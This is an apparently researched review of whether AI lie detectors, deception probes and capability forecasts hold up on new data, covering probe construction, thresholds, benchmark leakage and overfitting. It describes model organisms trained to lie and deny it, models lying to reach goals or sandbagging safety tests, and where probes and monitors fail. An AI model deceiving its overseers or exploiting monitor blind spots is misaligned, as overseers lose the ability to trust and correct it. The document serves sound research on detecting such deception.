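# Do claimed misalignment detectors and AI capability forecasts hold up on new data?

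## What counts as a test on new data?

AI safety research relies on two kinds of prediction. A misalignment detector is any method that classifies a model or an output as deceptive or otherwise at odds with what the model's developers intended. A capability forecast predicts what later models will be able to do. An out-of-sample test checks whether a detector or forecast still works on data that played no part in finding, fitting or choosing it.

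At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors in *Did you lie?*. One, the Apollo probe from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, computes a score from a language model's internal state as the model answers, and a high score marks the answer as a lie. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted in February 2025 that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems checked by hand, and that agents with only simple tools would solve 54%. Other forecasts concern a capability jump, a gain in measured ability much larger than the earlier trend implied.

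### Probes, model organisms and chain of thought

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To build the Apollo probe, Cooney and colleagues paired short factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, recorded the activations at one layer, and fitted a classifier to separate the two sets.

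Researchers don't have highly capable models that lie about their own aims, so they build substitutes called model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour. Cooney and colleagues made 13. One treats every user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine word endings in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To make it, they wrote an instruction describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses under that instruction, lightly edited them, and trained the model on the edited responses without the instruction.

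Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can also serve as evidence. Cooney and colleagues gave whole transcripts, including the reasoning, to a separate model, which rated its confidence that the first model had lied on a scale from 0 to 10. They counted ratings of 8 or above as lies. This method depends on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the answer, which it may not do.

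### Scores for detectors and forecasts

Scoring a detector requires ground truth, the correct labels for the test cases. If a detector flags 73 of 100 lies and 1 of 100 honest answers, its true positive rate, the share of bad cases it flags, is 73%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on bad cases and the accuracy on harmless ones, here (0.73 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.86. Guessing scores 0.5. A detector that never flags anything also scores 0.5, since it gets every honest answer right and every lie wrong.

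A probe outputs a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a lie, and that choice can greatly change the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens (words or pieces of words) pooled across all the calibration answers, whereas the described method used one averaged score per answer. Correcting the threshold lowered the true positive rate on the same roleplay dataset from 96% to 73.2%. In their own tests, Cooney and colleagues set the 1% false positive rate on ordinary answers to everyday instructions, so the probe may flag other kinds of honest answers more often.

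AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still classify cases little better than chance. On the model organisms of Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. The lies still tended to score higher than the honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated the two well.

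Forecasts need other measures. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the usual measure is root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 3 and 4 percentage points give √((9 + 16) / 2), or about 3.5. For a probability, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

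Average scores like these can reward gambling when the answers to the questions are correlated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who answers them all as if one candidate were certain to win the presidential election will score very badly half the time and very well the other half. This gives the forecaster a better chance of ranking first than honestly stating uncertainty would.

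### Three reasons for failure

Overfitting means fitting accidents of the available data, so that accuracy falls on new data even of the same kind. Medical statisticians have studied it for longer than AI researchers have, and Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They used four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise to predict deaths in hospital after an injury. Fitted to all 20,207 patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.815. They then fitted the model to smaller samples and scored it each time on the same patients it had been fitted to. With the smallest samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average far too high. With very large samples, the excess almost disappeared. Data mining, in which researchers search many candidate predictors and report the ones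 that fit without allowing for the search, inflates results in a similar way.

A predictor can also fail because of distribution shift, meaning that the new data differ in kind from the old. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A predictor that had learned this relation exactly would still work, but most learn an approximation that is accurate only near the cases they were fitted to. At other times the relation itself changes. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University on failed data-mining projects cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from search queries and stopped working once the link between searches and illness had changed.

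Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced one such failure to narrow training data rather than a limit on what probes can detect. Probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks broke down under distribution shift. When Kumar trained probes on text in varied styles, their average AUROC on styles absent from the training data was between 0.979 and 0.983 for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. This result does not show whether varied training data also helps when the motive for lying is new.

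The remaining reason is that the labels never measured the thing claimed. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit violence if released, but the records show only whether the police made an arrest. Lie detection has a similar problem, because a model trained to state a falsehood may have come to believe it, in which case it is not lying. More data will not expose this fault if the test cases have the same wrong labels as the training cases, because the predictor will still pass.

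### Tests in order of distance from the original data

The test closest to the original data is a random split, in which researchers shuffle one dataset, build the predictor on one part and score it on the rest. Passing is evidence against overfitting, but against few other problems. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts independent, since both come from the same source. They advise against random splits altogether because splitting wastes data when there are few cases, adds almost nothing when there are very many, and tempts researchers to reshuffle until they get a result they like. A random split also can't reveal a flaw that both parts share. In a student project described in the Carnegie Mellon University notes, a classifier separated healthy from diseased tissue extremely well on held-back images but failed on new ones. The pathologists had photographed the healthy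 samples with light from the left and the diseased samples with light from the right, and the classifier had learned to detect the direction of the light.

A separately collected dataset removes such quirks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) covers five deception probes, three of which reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training set. On a separate collection named AI Liar, four of the five stayed above 0.95, so those four do not depend on one collection of examples. But AI Liar shares a design with the training data. In both, the honest and deceptive answers are identical, character for character, and only the instructions before them make one deceptive.

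The same five probes were also tested on a new kind of behaviour, using a dataset called Roleplaying in which the deception lies in what the answer states. The best probe scored 0.706. The best score on the two new datasets combined was 0.722, which does not represent either one well. Success on a new kind of behaviour would suggest that a probe responds to something deceptive answers share across settings. It would not show whether the probe detects kinds of deception that the researchers did not think to include.

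Researchers can also test a detector on a new model. They cannot simply move a probe from one model to another, because the two models' activations do not correspond, so they reuse the fitting procedure instead. Cooney and colleagues refitted the Apollo probe to each of 31 models and tested it on lies that the models told under instruction. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B, a small model, to 0.95 on several larger ones. A procedure that works across such a range of models does not depend on one lucky choice of model. However, Cooney and colleagues had tuned its settings on other lies of the same general type, so they did not test it on a new kind of behaviour.

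Outcomes that did not exist when the designers fixed the predictor are the furthest from the data used to build it. Predicting them is the natural test for a forecast. Randomly splitting models into training and test sets is a poor substitute, because results from 2025 could then help "predict" results from 2023. Testing a detector this way would mean freezing its weights and threshold before anyone collects the lies it will be tested on.

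Data from a later period can still be very similar to the data used to build a model. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of advice to medical researchers, ranks a test on a later period as a weak form of validation. Next year's patients at the same hospital may closely resemble this year's. Testing on future outcomes does, however, keep the designer's knowledge of those outcomes from influencing the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one favourable result elsewhere cannot show that a model works everywhere, and recommends testing across many places and over time.

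### Backtests and prospective tests

Waiting for new results is slow, so forecasters usually begin with a backtest, in which they fit a method on older data and score it on later data they already have. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each of six methods on all the earlier groups. The best method used release date to predict a single summary of a model's results on many benchmarks, then used that summary to predict the score on a particular benchmark. Its root-mean-square error was 0.082, or about 8 percentage points. Predicting the benchmark score directly from release date gave an error of 0.125, and the worst method gave 0.197. For the forecast of 87%, they used the second-best method, which had an error of 0.095. It replaces the summary with ratings from a public site where users compare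 the answers of two models, and those ratings existed for almost every leading model.

The procedure never fits on later models to predict earlier ones. But all 38 results were available when Pimpale and colleagues designed the six methods, and the winning method's error of 0.082 comes from the same data used to select it. They calculated these errors only on models at the frontier of performance, and they warn that the figures are noisy because this left few data points.

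Seismologists faced this problem earlier. In *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) point out that a modeller may know features of the test data and build them into the model, consciously or not. To prevent this, they use prospective tests, which score predictions fixed before the outcomes exist. Teams forecasting earthquakes in California had to submit complete forecasts before 1 January 2006, and the test then ran for five years. In such tests, everyone agrees in advance on the region, the data and the scoring, and nobody may reinterpret anything afterwards.

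When the forecaster is a language model, the outcome can leak in other ways. If a question resolved before the model's training data end, the model may recall the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the resulting inflation as the amount by which a backtest understates the model's error without leakage, and tries to estimate it. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the question is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes would not be possible until 2026. Search tools can leak information even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date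 became associated with politics only in January 2021.

Philosophers have long disputed whether the timing of a prediction matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes held that it does not. Keynes thought that support for a hypothesis comes from the data and any independent grounds for it, so a mere guess is no better supported for having been made before the facts that confirm it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a narrower defence of prediction, based on overfitting. In their example, Penny builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If both theories are open to inspection, one can score each directly, for example by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data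 and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. The order of events then adds nothing. But if nobody can see how the theories came about, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, which Annie lacks.

Capability forecasts fall somewhere between these cases. A reader can count the parameters in a published curve, but can't tell how many other curves its designers tried and dropped, or what they already knew about the models they tested it on. A prospective test makes that history much less important, but it takes months or years, so most published scores for forecasting methods come from backtests.

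## How does searching through data produce predictors that later fail?

A search through enough useless indicators will almost always turn up one that seems to work. By convention, an indicator passes a statistical test if a useless one would fit the data at least that well no more than 5% of the time. Each useless indicator therefore has a 95% chance of failing. If k of them are independent, they all fail with probability 0.95^k, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 64% for 20 indicators and 99.4% for 100, of which five will pass on average.

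In a small dataset, the best-fitting of many useless indicators also looks strong. The usual measure of fit is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation. With ten data points, a correlation of about 0.63 in either direction is enough to pass the usual 5% significance test. The best of 100 useless indicators will usually have a correlation well beyond that. The table gives the median of the strongest correlation, ignoring its sign, for normally distributed data.

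| Useless indicators tried | Chance that at least one passes | Best correlation, 10 data points | Best correlation, 1,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.79 | 0.09 |

On new data the winner has no advantage over the indicators it beat, and its expected correlation is zero.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts and ten data points, an indicator needs a correlation of about 0.84 to pass, which many genuine but moderate predictors won't reach. The correction is stricter than necessary when the indicators are similar, because similar indicators tend to pass or fail together. It also requires an accurate count of the attempts, which even the researcher often doesn't have.

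### Choices made after seeing the data

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how researchers can search through data without noticing. In what they call fishing, a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. More often, they think, a researcher runs only one test but, after seeing the data, decides details such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. Different data would have led to different choices, so the usual 5% false-positive rate no longer holds.

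One of their examples is a psychology study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. In the same journal that year, Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy also combined red with pink, although a result for either colour alone would have supported their theory.

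Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but object that one hypothesis corresponds to many possible statistical tests. This objection is odd in that it depends on what the researchers would have done with data they never had. Gelman and Loken answer that a significance test also depends on unobserved data, because it estimates how often chance would produce a result this extreme. If other data would have led the researchers to another test, that estimate is wrong.

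The number of possible analyses grows quickly with each choice an analyst makes. The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University go through the choices behind a study of COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They include whether violence means an arrest or a conviction, whether to follow people for two years or some other period, whether to count a person once or once per arrest, and what to do with incomplete records. Five such choices with three options each allow 243 analyses. These analyses overlap too much for the formula 1 − 0.95^k to apply directly, but together they provide far more opportunities for a chance result than a single analysis would.

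Work on AI involves the same kind of choices. Someone building a probe has to choose a layer, a way to combine token scores, and a threshold. Changing only how the Apollo probe's threshold was set greatly changed the result. Anyone looking for a bend in an AI progress trend also has to choose where to put it.

### Test answers in the training data

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a predictor while someone is building it. It can be slight, as in the Carnegie Mellon University notes' example of researchers who rescale their data using the mean and variance of the whole dataset, including the part they later use for testing. It can be much worse with language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of public text, which may contain the test and its answers.

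SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, is a well-documented case. Its 500 problems come from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue's description and the unrepaired code, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two separate faults with it.

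Many of the benchmark's tasks were defective. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, of which the 82 problems make up about 16%.

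OpenAI tested for leakage separately. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. Each of the three reproduced the original human fix, or details of the task word for word, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it, because training had given them information that the faulty tests required and the description omitted. For example, the tests for one task expected a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that the software had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1.

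OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting scores. The audit found leakage in models from three companies but did not estimate how many points it added. As a rough indication, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is close to the 6-percentage-point rise in the best published score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the previous six months. Leakage may not explain all 31 solutions, but it could plausibly account for a gain of that size. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

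Leakage also affects backtests of language models that make forecasts. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could infer the answer from the date of scoring for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection and at least 10% in another. In a third collection, whose creators had written the questions from later news reports, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the wording of a question can reveal its answer.

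### How much predictors have decayed in finance and public health

Finance has a long record of published predictors, and *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tests 97 of them. Each is a characteristic of companies or their shares that one of 80 academic studies had linked to later returns. For each characteristic, the paper constructs an imaginary portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks that should do best according to the original study and sells short the fifth that should do worst. It compares the portfolio's return in three periods: the years used in the original study, the time from the end of those years until publication (56 months on average), and the time after publication.

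In the original periods the portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month. Between the end of the original data and publication, the average return was 0.150 percentage points, or 26%, lower. It would have disappeared entirely in that gap if the predictors had been purely products of data mining. After publication, the return was 0.337 percentage points, or 58%, below its original level. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline as an upper limit on the effect of data mining and other statistical biases, because some traders probably heard of the results before publication and reduced the profits by trading on them. They attribute the difference between the two declines, 32 percentage points, to trading by investors who had read the research.

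Several findings support that division. After publication, returns declined more for portfolios of stocks that are easy and inexpensive to trade, where investors can most readily act on a discovery, and trading in the affected stocks increased. Returns also declined more for predictors with higher original returns. This fits the trading explanation, since bigger profits attract more money, but selecting lucky results would produce the same pattern, because the highest original returns tend to owe the most to luck.

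The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft covered 82 predictors and put the decline before publication at about 10%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the decline after it at about 35%. The estimated decline before publication more than doubled in the later version, which covered 97 predictors and may have differed in other ways. A later paper, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that the decay in risk-adjusted performance was about 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This could mean that traders now react faster, or that researchers now search harder.

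Google Flu Trends illustrates both causes. To estimate how many people would visit a doctor with influenza-like illness, its developers searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. If the data points had been independent, even the best of 50 million unrelated terms would typically have reached a correlation of only about 0.17. But influenza in America comes back every winter, and so do many other things. A term that follows the seasons can match hundreds of data points at once, so the data provided far fewer than 1,152 independent tests. The developers had to remove terms about high-school basketball by hand. When swine flu spread outside the usual season in 2009, the system missed it completely.

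Google revised the model that year, but it later failed in another way. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point more than double the official figures. Over the test period, Google Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from slightly older official reports. Combining the search data with the official reports reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data were still useful. Changes to Google's search engine probably caused the overestimates. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have led more people without flu to search for it. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 search terms the model used.

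### Test sets that thousands of people reuse

Machine learning researchers routinely break the rule that a test set should be used only once. They score a model on it, adjust the model, and score it again, and thousands of people have done this for years on the most popular benchmarks. Measurements have mostly shown that luck contributes little to the published scores, although by the arithmetic above it should contribute a great deal.

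In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period and, like the original creators, paid online workers to check the labels. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

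"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" considers three possible causes of the drop in accuracy on new test sets: bad luck in the new sample, adaptation of the models to the old test set, and a difference in kind between old and new images. The new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images, so luck accounts for about 1 point at most. To separate the other two causes, the paper compares many models from different years. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. A model with 90% on the old test would score about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would score about 88%, so a 5-point lead grew to more than 8. The ranking of the models hardly changed on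 either dataset.

The drop therefore seems to come from the images. When Recht and colleagues built a version of the new ImageNet test from only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy. Small differences in how people selected and checked the images had apparently made the new test harder. The original scores could still be inflated by the same amount for every model, since an equal loss across models would change neither their ranking nor the slope.

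A larger study avoids the difficulty by keeping the kind of data constant. On Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, participants submit predictions for a whole test set. During the contest, the site shows them their scores on a random part of the test set, the public part. It then picks the winner by scores on the rest. Because the split is random, a gap between the two scores mostly reflects luck or adaptation to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

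In most contests the scores agreed closely. The top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt, showed some signs of overfitting, but in contests scored by accuracy the effect was typically around 1 percentage point or less. The most popular of these had 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of a test set. The contest with the largest gap supports this, because its organisers confirmed that the two parts of the data differed in kind.

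Large test sets explain much of this result. If 100 detectors guess at random on 100 cases, half of which are lies, the best will get about 63% right on average. On 10,000 cases the best will get only about 51%, and even the best of 35,000 independent guessers would get only about 52%. Contest submissions are also far from independent, because many participants use the same standard software and make similar mistakes. Where real improvements are available, people who keep adjusting their models tend to find them, and these improvements are much larger than the advantage luck can give.

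### Small test sets

This protection does not automatically extend to small datasets. Of the four contests with unusually large gaps, one had the uneven split. The other three had either a small public part (90 cases) or a small private part (100 and 209 cases). Roelofs and colleagues do not count these three as examples of adaptation, partly because scores on so few cases vary a good deal by chance. They tentatively suggest that a test set needs at least 10,000 examples to guard against adaptation.

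The remaining contest had about 4,000 test cases, but all of them were brain recordings from seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so the effective size of the test was much closer to seven than to 4,000. Tests of misalignment detectors can have the same structure. Cooney and colleagues had 13 model organisms, and each could produce any number of answers. Thousands of answers would measure a detector's performance on those 13 models precisely, but would give much less evidence about how it performs on other models.

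Suppose someone tests 100 useless detectors on 13 models, and each detector makes one guess about each model, with an even chance of being right. The chance that at least one detector gets 11 or more right is 68%. Real candidates usually resemble each other, so 100 versions of a probe are less likely to produce such a score by chance than 100 independent detectors. But nobody knows how much less likely, and the count usually leaves out versions the researcher tried and forgot.

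Capability forecasts are based on similarly few cases. Pimpale and colleagues had 38 models, which were related because the same companies built many of them with similar methods. They compared six forecasting methods, a small search by the standards of finance, but luck can affect results much more with 38 related models than with the 10,000 images of a rebuilt ImageNet.

Results from small datasets can also change because the new data differs from the old. Recht and colleagues tried hard to reproduce an existing test, yet models scored more than 10 points lower on their version. Two research groups that independently write examples of lying will produce datasets that differ much more than those two tests did, in the topics, the instructions and what counts as a lie. So when a detector fails on a second small dataset, we can't tell from that failure alone whether it had fitted chance patterns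 in the first dataset or met a different kind of case in the second.

### Whether it matters that a prediction came first

Hidden searches are also relevant to an old dispute over whether data support a theory more when the theory predicted them than when it was built to fit them. Mill and Keynes held that only the data and any independent grounds for the theory matter, while Hitchcock and Sober (2004) valued a successful prediction as a sign that the theorist did not overfit. The two sides disagree in practice when a reader doesn't know how many attempts came before a published result.

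Suppose a researcher announces that an indicator has a correlation of 0.7 with ten past measurements of AI progress. If she tried only that one, a useless indicator had a 2.4% chance of doing this well. If a genuine predictor would reach 0.7 half the time, the result is about 21 times as likely from a genuine predictor as from a useless one, which is substantial evidence that the indicator is genuine. If she tried 100 indicators, there was a 91% chance that at least one would do this well even if all of them were useless, so the result is almost no evidence. The correlation is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the correlation can't tell whether the factor is 21 or close to 1.

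Now suppose the researcher publishes the indicator and then waits for ten new measurements. A useless indicator has a 1.2% chance of reaching 0.7 again in the same direction. A genuine one still has a 50% chance, so success multiplies the odds that the indicator is real by about 41. That factor is the same whether she had discarded no candidates or 99, so a prediction is stronger evidence here than a fit made afterwards.

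A defender of Mill and Keynes can reply that the reader of the first announcement was missing evidence. The 99 failures are also facts about the theory and the data, and once the reader knows about all of them, the order of events adds nothing. Ten old measurements that nobody had looked at would serve as well as ten new ones. This reply is correct, so the advantage of prediction is practical. It guarantees that the researcher could not have fitted the indicator to the new measurements. However, a reader needs the record of failures to use this reply, and published work rarely includes one.

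The other way to follow Keynes is to put more weight on the independent grounds. Gelman and Loken discuss an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem in which subjects seemed to foresee the position of erotic pictures on a screen. They guessed correctly 53.1% of the time, against the 50% expected from chance. Someone who began with no opinion about the true success rate would, after seeing this result, be more than 99% sure that it was above half. Gelman and Loken reject that starting point because earlier attempts to demonstrate precognition had not succeeded consistently. Starting out sceptical deals with the hidden search in this case, but only because a long history justifies the scepticism. A new indicator of AI progress or a new method of detecting lies has little history, so two reasonable readers could start with very different opinions and still disagree just as much after seeing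 the data.

Predictions made in advance can still mislead if only the successes become known. Suppose 64 forecasters each guess the outcomes of six yes-or-no events by tossing a coin. There is a 63% chance that at least one gets all six right, and that person can truthfully claim a perfect record of advance predictions. This is the same search as before, with forecasters in place of indicators. Readers can judge such a record only if they also know how many other forecasters there were, and a public register of forecasts can supply that number if it keeps the failures too.

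## Do misalignment detectors work on cases unlike those they were built from?

Published lie detectors usually do well on lies like those their designers used and much worse on lies of another kind. On some new datasets, they score honest answers as more likely to be lies than the actual lies, which is worse than guessing. How much their performance drops depends on the detector's input and on what has changed in the new cases.

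### How to build a deception probe

The usual method comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* applies it to the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting from 306 true facts. Each fact appears in two conversations that are identical except for the opening instruction, which describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the researchers write the reply themselves, leaving off the last five words. For example, one reply stops at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which could still end truthfully or falsely.

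The researchers run both conversations through the model and record the activations at one layer for the words of the unfinished fact. They skip the instruction because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a classifier could tell the conversations apart from that word alone. The words of the fact are the same in both conversations, but their activations differ because they also reflect the preceding text. The researchers hope this difference captures an intention to deceive.

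The next step is to fit a classifier to the activations. The simplest method subtracts the average activations in the honest conversations, μ⁻, from those in the deceptive ones, μ⁺, to get a direction, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. A new answer with activations x is scored by multiplying each activation by its entry in θ and adding the results, which is written θ · x. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (1, 4) in the honest conversations and (3, 5) in the deceptive ones, so that θ is (2, 1). A new answer with activations (2, 5) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 9, between the honest average of 6 and the deceptive average of 11. For an answer of many words, the score is usually the average over all the words.

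Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used logistic regression instead. It chooses weights w and a constant b to bring 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)) close to 1 for the deceptive conversations and close to 0 for the honest ones, with a penalty on large weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per word at each layer, far more than there are facts. Many different sets of weights will therefore separate the training conversations perfectly, but they can classify other conversations differently. Some may respond to role-play, or to any unusual instruction, rather than to deception.

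The last step is to set the threshold, which is done without any examples of lies. Cooney and colleagues ran their detectors on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and set each threshold so that 1% of those answers scored above it. In the example with two activations, suppose the threshold is 9.5. If all the lies of some new kind score 9 and honest answers to the same questions score 7, the probe scores every lie above every honest answer but flags none of the lies, because they are all below the threshold.

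A probe's performance depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, which anyone following the recipe has to choose. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on another small model, Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the words whose activations they used. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the options compared, which included only three layers. Still, instructions such as "pretend you are a deceptive person" seem to affect what a probe detects more than the facts do.

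### The early claims

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier detector that needs no access to activations. After a possible lie, the researchers asked the model the same 48 yes-or-no questions, all unrelated to the lie. Some were about lying in general, some about simple facts, and some had no right answer, including one in an invented language. They reset the conversation between questions and fitted a logistic regression to the answers. All the training examples came from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie or be honest when answering factual questions.

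They then froze the weights and tested the detector on other lies and other models.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, lies told to reach a goal | 0.76 |
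| Wrong answers after misleading examples | 0.69 |
| Wrong answers that agree with the user's suggestion | 0.42 |

The test of lies told to reach a goal used 52 scenarios that gave the model a motive to lie but no instruction to do so. In one, the model plays a salesperson whose customer asks about a phone's battery, which runs down quickly. These lies are closer than the training lies to what safety researchers worry about, and they were much harder for the detector to identify.

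Pacchiardi and colleagues also found a likely reason. The detector's output closely followed the probability that the model would lie in its next answers, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. A model instructed to lie tends to keep lying, and its answers to the follow-up questions reveal that. But a salesperson who misleads a customer about a battery has no reason to lie about unrelated facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. A version of the detector that used only the factual questions scored 0.53 on lies told to reach a goal, barely better than guessing.

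Replacing the yes-or-no answers with the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" raised the score on agreement with the user from 0.42 to 0.74. The change also helped in nearly all the other tests, so the gain on this one is unlikely to be luck. The detector still needs a threshold. One threshold would have worked for many of the experiments, but some needed a different one, and finding it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

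Probes offered a way to detect the lie itself instead of relying on the model's later behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on the paired facts and reported an AUROC above 0.96 on far more elaborate deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a safety test. They also reported a true positive rate of at least 96%, which fell to 73.2% on their roleplay data once Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the share of lies the probes detected. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, one of the original authors, for feedback but do not report a response to the correction.

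### Lies on instruction and lies from training

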